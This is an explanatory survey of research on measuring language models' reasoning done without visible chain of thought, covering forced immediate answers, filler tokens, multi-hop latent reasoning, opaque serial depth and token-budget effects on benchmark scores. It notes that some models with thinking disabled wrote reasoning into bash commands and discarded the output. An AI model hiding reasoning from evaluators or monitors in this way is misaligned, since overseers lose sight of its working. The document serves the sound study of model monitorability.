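Many developers of open models release a "thinking" version for hard problems and an "instruct" version that is supposed to answer directly. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that the instruct version can be a badly misleading baseline. Qwen3 Instruct models wrote thousands of tokens before answering problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students. The text included self-directed questions, hesitations and partial attempts, much like the reasoning of a thinking model. Several other recent instruct models did the same.

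The first Qwen3 models performed moderately on AIME with thinking turned off. A later model, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher, but it reasoned at length in its visible output. Listing both as "non-thinking" in a table would therefore misleadingly suggest a large improvement in answering without reasoning. Better training may account for some of the gain, but the two scores alone don't show how much. Unlike hidden reasoning, visible reasoning is part of the reply, so an evaluator who saves the full reply can count it.

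Marie built AIME-Instruct to examine the problem. The test uses the original AIME problems with a new prompt and new rules intended to isolate non-thinking behavior. Each model attempts the problems under several token caps and once without a cap, which approximates the usual setup. The recent models include Qwen3 Instruct, Ministral 3 Instruct, RNJ-1 and OLMo 3 Instruct. The comparison group includes older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, as well as early Qwen3 models with thinking turned off.

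A token cap can reveal differences between models that score the same without one. Suppose two instruct models both solve 60% of the problems without a cap. If a cap of 1,000 tokens reduces one to 50% and the other to 15%, the second depends much more on long written reasoning. Marie found that many instruct models need substantial reasoning to solve AIME problems and that the amount varies widely between models, and therefore argues that evaluators should report the number of tokens along with accuracy. A capped score measures what a model can deliver within the limit, so it may understate what a model that was close to finishing had already worked out.

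Commercial settings can have equally misleading names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled" but accepts "between_tools", which turns off thinking before the answer. If the test includes tools, the model can still write notes between calls about what it has found and what it will do next. When a note records an intermediate result, that result goes back into the model's input and can help with the next step, although Anthropic describes these notes as progress updates for the person watching, not as reasoning. In a test without tools, the response contains only text, and the evaluator can inspect all of it.

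A model with thinking disabled can still reason inside its tool calls. Ronacher reports that some older models did this with the bash tool, which runs commands on a computer. They wrote their thoughts into a command that prints text and discarded the output. He adds that a custom tool named "think" can also draw out reasoning. He doesn't say how often either happens. An evaluator can avoid the problem by providing no tools, or detect it by reading the full text of every call.

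### Ways to force an immediate answer

The easiest method is to ask the model to answer without reasoning first. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer arithmetic and competition problems immediately in a fixed format, with just a number and no explanation. The prompt also included ten solved examples, formatted as earlier exchanges in which the model had answered immediately.

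Telling a model not to reason doesn't prevent it from doing so, so its no-reasoning score can be too high. Examples make the model more likely to comply, but they may also teach it something about the task. If only the no-reasoning run includes examples, the comparison will understate the benefit of reasoning.

Small changes to the prompt can change a model's score substantially. In later experiments, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to recall and add two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. With no examples in the prompt, its score rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. The model had to answer immediately in both cases, so 64.7% understated what it could do without written reasoning.

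A stricter method is to write the beginning of the model's reply. Greenblatt started the replies of Claude models with "Answer:", leaving the model to supply the number. This makes the model less likely to reason before answering, though it can still write its working after the label. It may also lower the score, because a model trained to reason first has had little practice at continuing from that point. The other models in the 2025 experiments did not support this method, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. Differences in score between the two groups could therefore reflect the change in method. The method is also becoming less available, as Anthropic's API has rejected pre-filled replies since Claude 4.6.

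An evaluator can require some Claude models to submit their answer through a tool call. Anthropic states that when a model accepts this requirement, its response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. This would work on Claude Fable 5, which has no off setting, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject forced tool calls too. The tool should accept only a number or a short name, because a free text field would give the model room to reason and could raise the score.

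Another option is a short output cap, which can bias a score in either direction. On easy problems, a cap may still leave room for some written reasoning. Twenty tokens might be enough to write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18", which is the whole calculation for Janet's ducks. On a model with hidden reasoning, the cap usually covers the hidden tokens too, so the model may use all twenty on reasoning and return nothing. A score of zero may then show only that the model started to reason. The user who tried to turn off thinking on Gemini 3 Flash found that a cap of 2,048 tokens left only about 80 for the content.

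A format check can catch visible reasoning that is short enough to fit under a cap. In the 2026 experiments, Greenblatt accepted only replies that began with the answer or with one of a few stock phrases, such as "the answer is", followed by the answer. Replies that named an intermediate fact first counted as wrong, even if they ended with the correct answer. This keeps visible reasoning out of the score, but it also penalises correct answers that are badly phrased. The check can't detect reasoning that the provider hides.

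Open models allow a more direct test. Carlon and colleagues close the model's reasoning block themselves and count the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model cannot write anything first. To check the method, they applied it to reasoning the models had completed, and the result matched the model's own final answer in at least 98.3% of cases.

This method avoids formatting failures, but it always produces an answer, even when the model was not about to give one. On a question with ten options, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Carlon and colleagues therefore also report how much of the total probability falls on valid options. A low figure would suggest that the model was about to write something else. The method requires access to the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which rules it out for most commercial models.

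### Greenblatt's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro has no off setting, so Greenblatt combined several of these methods. The questions required a chain of facts. A two-step question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died, so the model has to find the age and then the element. The procedure was as follows:

1. The prompt included 20 solved examples, because Gemini models reasoned much less often when they had them.
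2. Greenblatt sent the request through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and supplied the beginning of the reply.
3. The reply could contain at most 20 tokens.
4. If OpenRouter returned any reasoning, Greenblatt marked the response wrong, even if the answer was correct.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly in its best setup. The fourth rule makes this figure too low if the model sometimes reasoned. Suppose it answers a share *a* of questions correctly when it doesn't reason, and a share *r* of its responses contain reasoning. If it reasons equally often on easy and hard questions, then:

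measured score = *a* × (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 10%, a model that scored 60% would have been right about 67% of the time when it answered immediately. Dropping the disqualified responses would avoid this penalty, but if the model reasons more often on hard questions, the remaining questions would be easier and the score would be biased upwards.

The test could also greatly overstate what a model can do without reasoning, because Greenblatt could disqualify a response only if OpenRouter returned its reasoning. If the service sometimes dropped the reasoning field, an answer produced with hidden reasoning would look immediate and could earn full marks. Greenblatt put the chance that something like this had significantly inflated the results at a bit under 10%, and gave several reasons for thinking it unlikely.

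The best of these is that Gemini did no better than chance, or barely better, on four-step questions. Such questions are easy with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of them correctly that way. If unreported reasoning had produced most of Gemini's correct answers to two-step questions, it should have produced many on four-step questions too. The 20-token cap weakens this argument slightly, since a very short piece of hidden reasoning might be enough for two steps but not for four. But Greenblatt also tried a much higher cap, which should have raised the scores if Gemini was using hidden reasoning, and they hardly changed.

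These checks make a large leak unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. OpenRouter presumably has records that would settle the question. A usage record from Google showing zero thinking tokens would also help, if the evaluator had first confirmed that the thinking-token count was reliable for that model.

The procedure also has a subtler weakness because it measures the model in an unusual state. Greenblatt usually ran the models with some randomness in their choice of tokens. On one question, Gemini consistently reasoned when Greenblatt removed the randomness, which made the test invalid. When Greenblatt used a little randomness and retried until Gemini answered without reasoning, it was right eight times out of eight. This shows that Gemini can answer the question immediately, but not that it normally would. Greenblatt also notes that the unfamiliar setup may have made the model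 perform worse.

Comparisons between prompts can also be distorted, because the share of disqualified responses can change with the prompt. When Greenblatt added filler tokens (contentless text placed after the problem) in the 2025 arithmetic experiments, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 43.2% to 56.8%. The filler may have disrupted Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic, or it may have made the model start reasoning more often, which would disqualify more responses and lower its score. In the 2026 experiments, Gemini models did return reasoning at much higher rates with some amounts of filler. Reporting the share of disqualified responses for each prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

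## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

A model may have reasoned its way to an answer internally even when an accurate count shows zero reasoning tokens. The sums in the problem about Janet's ducks are easily small enough for this. To find out how much more a model can do in its layers, some researchers give it difficult questions to answer immediately. Others study the network's design and calculate how long a chain of computation could fit between one readable token and the next.

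### Answering by choosing a language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, built a test in which the model shows its conclusion by the language it replies in. For example, a prompt might start with an instruction to respond in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, followed by an unrelated task. The model has to compare the sums before it writes anything, because its first word will already be in one language or the other. A ten-token limit leaves little room for visible working.

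The prompt is in English, and the correct response is always in another language. Models tend to reply in the language of the prompt, so a model that ignores the condition gets the item wrong. The test has 250 problems for each of eight kinds of reasoning: arithmetic, causal, logical, moral, social, spatial, temporal and linguistic. Each problem appears twice, with the two conditions in opposite orders, for a total of 4,000 items. Hagendorff and Fabi left out reasoning models, partly because those could have worked out the right language in hidden tokens.

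GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models at 74.7%, ahead of Grok-2 at 67.2% and Llama 3.1 405B at 65.6%. Llama 4 Scout scored 11.5%. Picking one of the two languages at random would give about 50%, so Llama 4 Scout's score probably reflects a strong tendency to reply in English. The test therefore measures both the ability to work out the condition and the ability to override a habit, and it may understate the internal reasoning of a model that is bad only at overriding the habit.

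A score could also be too high if a model treats the mention of another language as a cue to switch, without evaluating the condition. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items in reverse, with English as the correct response. The models averaged 86.5%, which they could not have done by always switching, and Hagendorff and Fabi conclude that shortcuts are unlikely to be a major factor. But a model that always replied in English would score 100% on the reversed items, so only a high score on both versions shows that a model used the condition. An average over all the models can't show which of them did.

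Hagendorff and Fabi accept that they can't rule out shortcuts in every case. They also tried 500 items with steadily larger numbers, in which the model had to reply in English if a sum equalled a stated figure and in another language otherwise. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4%. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8%, although it had scored only 39.9% on the main test, and they suspect that it used a shortcut. The stated figure was always wrong, so a model could get every item right by always following the "otherwise" instruction.

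### What filler tokens add

The language test shows that models can do some reasoning internally, but not how much they lose by having to answer at once. Greenblatt's 2025 experiments allow that comparison. They used 907 easy competition problems, mostly from American and Hungarian school contests, which Greenblatt chose because better-known sets showed signs of contamination. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately in every condition but the last:

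| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45% |
| Immediate answer after filler counting from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| Immediate answer after the problem appeared five times | 51% |
| 12,000 reasoning tokens allowed | 90.6% |

Written reasoning doubled the score, so it matters a great deal even on easy problems. But the model solved 45% of them with no written steps, so it does a lot of work that a token count would miss. Filler text, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, closed about an eighth of the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning. The gain was small but far too consistent to be chance, which is odd because the numbers contain no information about the problem. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well.

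Filler can help because the network runs all its layers at every token position in its input, even where the token is meaningless. At each layer, a position can use what earlier positions computed in the layers below. Three hundred filler tokens therefore give the model at least 300 more positions where it can work on the problem before it has to answer. To answer (17 × 6) + (23 × 4), for example, the network could compute 102 at one filler position and 92 at another, then add them at the position where it produces the answer.

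Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, because they add positions to compute at but no layers. The model can use a result from its last layer in a later pass only if it writes that result as a token. Filler tokens are the same for every problem, so they can't record a result.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found direct evidence of this kind of work inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). They converted the network's internal state at each filler position into the tokens it most resembled. Across many such questions, the first number appeared in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did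 not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

A number that researchers can read from a network's internal states may play no part in its answer. To test whether the states at the filler positions affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues copied them from the model's run on one question into its run on another that differed only in the fact it asked for. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The researchers also found that filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the explanation that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since a position can't draw on text that comes after it.

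Greenblatt reported that adding filler affected Opus 4.5's performance, but that changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Greenblatt had tried changing the description after a reader suggested calling the numbers distractor tokens that gave the model space to forget the problem. The original prompt described them as extra space to process the problem, which might have hinted that a correct answer was expected. Such a hint would have been a simpler explanation for the effect.

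Extra computation on the question is still not the whole explanation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found cases in which filler raised a model's score even after they had stopped the filler positions from drawing on the question. The benefit there must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. It also varies a lot between models and tasks. These are some of their results on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers, with filler counting from 1 to 100:

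| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |

If the GPT-5.5 figures are right, a model released in 2026 does this arithmetic almost perfectly with no written reasoning, whereas GPT-5.2 got most of it wrong. An evaluator should check a jump that large for leaked reasoning before crediting it to the network's layers. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off through a setting on OpenRouter. They couldn't supply the start of the reply for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced those results. The warning also covers Opus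 4.6's 30-point gain from filler, the largest they report.

Models can also write their own filler. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, and it wrote its own in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 45.8% when it counted from 1 to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler. A usage record would include the counting as output tokens, but the counting contains nothing about the equations, so even a nonzero token count can miss internal computation.

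### Chains of facts

Arithmetic often splits into parts that a network can work on in parallel. Chained facts mostly don't, because each step needs the result of the one before. One of the three-step questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks for the birth year of the Best Actor winner for a film whose release year is 1900 plus Michael Faraday's age at death. Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a film released in 1975, and Nicholson was born in 1937. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing any of the steps.

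| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% | At or near chance |

For the reasons given earlier, there is a small risk that the Gemini figures include undetected hidden reasoning. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, so Opus 4's 7% on three steps is barely better than guessing. The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two steps and 3.9% on three.

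Filler nearly doubled Gemini's three-step score, which is surprising if filler can't lengthen a chain of computation. A likely reason is that recall is unreliable. With more positions, the network may recall an early fact more often, or recall it in an earlier layer and have more layers left for the remaining steps.

Recall also seems to be part of the problem with four-step questions. In a separate test, Greenblatt put a table of every possible answer to each step into the prompt, so the model only had to look them up. With repeats, Opus 4.5 got every two- and three-step question right and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Its network evidently has enough layers for four look-ups in a row, but the model has more trouble when it must also retrieve each fact from memory.

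A model's two-step reasoning score also depends heavily on which facts the questions use. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on questions about better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on the original questions, so scores don't always improve from one model to the next.

Smaller models have almost no ability to work out intermediate steps without writing them down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years that they had to work out through a second person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. On the two-step version, most scored close to random guessing, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that model's advantage.

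### A time horizon for immediate answers

Percentages on different question sets are hard to compare, so Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, converted the mathematics results into minutes. The method, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time a person would need for each problem. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.5, answering at once, the horizon was 3.5 minutes. Across successive models, it had doubled every nine months. If that trend had continued, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of nearly nine minutes.

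The weakness is that the human solving times are estimates from Opus 4.5 itself. Greenblatt asked the model, with reasoning turned on, how long the median participant in the AIME mathematics competition would take on each problem. Greenblatt thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred human timings.

If Opus consistently estimated twice the true human time, the real horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months because every model's horizon would halve. If it overestimated only the longer problems, the doubling time would also be wrong. Opus may also have rated some problems as quick because it found them easy. Its estimates would then partly reflect its own strengths, and the relation between human time and success would look stronger than it is.

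Even with accurate timings, the 3.5-minute figure for Opus 4.5 would apply only to easy competition mathematics, measured against people who are good at it, and not to mental work in general. Sheffield and colleagues point out that, more generally, such tests have no standard way to draw out what a model can do without writing. A simple prompt may fail to bring out some of its ability, while training it on similar questions may give it an ability it didn't have before.

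### Measuring the longest hidden chain

Opaque serial depth avoids these difficulties because researchers can calculate it from a model's design, without testing the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. In a standard model, people can read every token, so the count restarts at zero each time the model writes one, and the measure covers a single forward pass.

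To get a number, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, and the depth of a circuit is the number of steps on its longest path. Different circuits can compute the same result, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth of a network = the smallest longest path among all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function

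Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, even though looking up an answer is nothing like the network's computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a fixed weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
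2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four results by weights, which takes 1 step because the multiplications happen together. Adding the four products takes 2 steps, two additions at once and then one more. Replacing negatives takes another, for 4 steps in total.
3. The output unit multiplies the four new results by weights in 1 step and adds them in 2, which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. It is "at most" because this circuit simply follows the network's own operations, and a cleverer one might do the same job in fewer steps. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is almost certainly impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked them out by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths:

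| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Each step in a depth of 4,490 is one elementary operation on numbers inside the network. Recalling a single fact may take a great many of these steps, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text's length adds only 8 steps, or about 0.2%. Filler therefore helps almost entirely through parallel computation, because it adds many positions but hardly any depth. By contrast, 1,000 tokens of written reasoning add 1,000 sequential passes.

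The figures also depend on what counts as a simple operation. Sheffield and colleagues allow a step to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets them merge several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' steps into one. Their approximate formula for a standard model is:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 × log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network, *S* is the length of the text, and each logarithm is rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' detailed count is 1,954. Their software, which misses some of the savings they found by hand, gives 5,728. All three figures are valid upper bounds for the same model, so only depths calculated by the same method are comparable.

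### Designs that do more between readable tokens

In a standard model, the depth depends mainly on the number of layers. Other designs let results travel further without becoming text, so the same number of visible tokens can involve a much longer computation. Ignoring the slow-growing logarithms, the bounds grow like this:

| Design | What carries results forward unread | What the bound grows with |
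|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing beyond one pass | Layers |
| Recurrent | An internal state passed from one token to the next | Layers + tokens |
| Looped | The output of the layers, sent through them again | Layers × loops |
| Latent reasoning | The final internal state, fed back in as the next input | Layers × hidden steps |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored internal states | No fixed limit |

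Latent reasoning is the most obvious problem for token counts. A standard model has to reduce its final internal state to a single token before the next pass. A latent-reasoning model such as COCONUT, a research design from Meta, skips this and feeds the whole state back in. It could take 1,000 such steps, with 1,000 times the depth of one pass, and produce no reasoning text. If a provider reported only the text tokens, the usage record would show no reasoning tokens for a long calculation.

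Recurrence doesn't always add much depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can do most of that work in parallel. Since depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a standard model's.

Token counts also don't measure forward passes in diffusion models, which can produce many tokens in the same few passes. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it carries forward the current tokens, along with vectors that indicate which other tokens are likely at each position.

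Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated two depths for this model, depending on whether people can read what passes between rounds. If nobody can, the longest hidden chain runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If people can read the intermediate states, the count starts again at each round and the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the standard model. The 28.6-fold figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would give a ratio of roughly seven to ten.

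Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. They kept only the tokens in the vectors to which the model gave a probability above 3%, and its benchmark scores didn't fall. More than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, so they were mostly early guesses at what the model would write. This is good evidence that the vectors carry little that people can't read, at least in this model. A minority of the tokens remain unexplained, and Engels and colleagues caution that heavier training for correct answers could make the states of future models harder to read.

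Sheffield and colleagues' alternative definition, an early version of which appeared on Redwood Research's blog in September 2026, puts DiffusionGemma on the high side. They count a step as readable only if the model learned in its initial training to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. The step must also be limited to tokens whose meanings come from that training, and later changes must not make those tokens encode some other kind of data. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't meet these conditions, however well researchers can interpret them. A diffusion model that passes only tokens between rounds would meet them.

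The two groups disagree about what should count as reading a model's intermediate states. A developer can apply Sheffield and colleagues' rule before training a model, and the rule doesn't depend on interpretation methods that may stop working as models grow. But it can label a state opaque when researchers can read most of it. Engels and colleagues' evidence is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what DiffusionGemma did on a particular problem, if the evaluator has access to the intermediate states. Someone who sees only the finished text can't read those states under either definition.

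The order of a diffusion model's finished text can differ from the order in which the model wrote it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. By the fourth round its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the reasoning below the answer, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Many no-chain-of-thought tests assume that an answer at the start of a reply can't depend on reasoning that comes after it. This is true of standard models, but asking a diffusion model to answer first doesn't stop it from using written reasoning.

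Some of the model's working may never reach the reader. In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next terms, and replaced it afterwards.

### Why greater depth need not mean better reasoning

An upper bound on depth shows what a model's design allows, which may be more than the model has learned to do. A model with random weights has the same bound as a trained model of the same design, but it can't answer anything. Most of the small models in *Physics of Language Models* hadn't learned to do two look-ups in a row, even though that is a short computation compared with what these bounds allow.

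The bounds don't reliably rank models either. Under the method Engels and colleagues used, Gemma 4 26B A4B has a bound of 21,235 and the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of 13,750, but that is no reason to expect the larger model to be worse at working things out internally. Sheffield and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because every layer repeats a small adjustment to 16 numbers many times. Those repetitions add 12,200 steps to the model's longest path but almost certainly don't improve its ability to reason, which Sheffield and colleagues call a flaw in their definition.

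Models can also get much better at answering immediately while their depth hardly changes. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Over a similar period, Greenblatt's time horizon doubled every nine months. The comparison is loose because the horizon covers mainly closed models whose depths are secret, but it suggests that training has improved immediate answers more than added depth has.

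If a problem needs more sequential steps than a network can fit into one pass, a correct answer must come from written reasoning, recall or luck. But the upper bounds on steps per pass run into the thousands, and nobody knows the minimum number of steps for most benchmark questions. The bounds are far too high to rule out unwritten reasoning on a school arithmetic problem or a four-step chain of facts, so an evaluator still has to test the model.

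## How much does a score depend on the length of reasoning allowed?

A model's score usually rises with the number of tokens it may write before answering, at least for a while. Carlon and colleagues traced the rise for Qwen3-14B by cutting off its reasoning at fixed points and forcing an answer. These are the results on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
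| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No cut-off | 76.8% |

Any of these figures could appear in a table as the model's MMLU-Pro score. The first 2,048 tokens added about 20 percentage points, and later tokens added six. The content of the reasoning also mattered, since accuracy fell by about 18 points when the researchers swapped in reasoning from a different question.

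### A score is one point on a curve

A score applies to one combination of model, tasks, harness and token budget. If only the budget changes, the scores form a curve, and a published score is usually one point on it. Readers need to know which tokens count toward the budget to interpret the curve.

Total tokens are everything the model reads and writes across all its calls and attempts. Sequential tokens are those it has to generate one after another. Ten separate attempts of 100,000 generated tokens each add up to a million, but the longest chain is 100,000 tokens, and the attempts can run at the same time. The total is a better guide to cost, while the sequential length is a better guide to how far one line of reasoning can go.

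### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at UK AISI. Their main experiment tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The study also used the Institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which covered ten models on one and five on the other, always with feedback. The study covered 12 models in all, the newest from April 2026.

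The protocol was much more generous than usual:

- Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 100 million total tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- In the main experiment, when the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model, so that work could continue.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A guard ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

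The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget typical of published results and the study's own limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Study's budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 |
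| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (cybersecurity) | 71 | – | 50M | Not tested | Not given |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100M | Not tested | Not given |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large but vary widely between models. The FrontierMath sample also has only 12 problems, so each one is worth about eight points. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit counts only output tokens, while the study's budget also counts input tokens, so the starting point is a little too strict and the gain may be slightly overstated.

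In the study's main experiment, a larger budget allowed more calls to the model, but each call was still limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. That is four times the reasoning limit for one call, so most of the tokens were probably the attempt's own history, which the model rereads at every turn. A total of 30 million tokens therefore includes far fewer than 30 million tokens of reasoning.

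### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens for all six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before 64,000 tokens, and without feedback five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than the rest. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Terminal-Bench scores were still rising for all six models at 10 million tokens, and capture-the-flag scores were still rising for all ten models at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million.

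Terminal-Bench's curves were still climbing, but raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points because the increase was small. At the same rate on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

A flat score curve doesn't prove that a model has reached the limit of its ability. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2% used up the budget. A different harness might have prompted the model to try something new, so McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their protocol.

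### How the budget changes comparisons between models

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest token budgets, with HealthBench as the main exception. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. A test with a small budget would therefore understate the progress between generations. Most benchmarks covered only six models, so these tendencies are not precise estimates.

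McFadyen and colleagues also looked at where the progress came from. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not on all six benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse, and they were more consistent across attempts on five. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So the main change was that newer models could make use of a large token budget on hard tasks, an improvement that doesn't show up when the budget is small.

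### What correctness feedback adds

In the feedback condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first correct one. This is often called oracle feedback, because it comes from an answer key that the model would not normally have. Repeated submissions raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without, and on SWE-Bench Pro by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference to success on the other three benchmarks in the main experiment.

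A score with oracle feedback measures how often a model can find the right answer if something else checks each attempt. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each independent try, it would score 20% on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of ten tries is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The higher figure may be the relevant one for a programmer with a good set of tests, since the tests can reject the failures, whereas a patient asking a medical question has no such check.

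McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, so even the condition without feedback was more lenient than a single attempt. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it.

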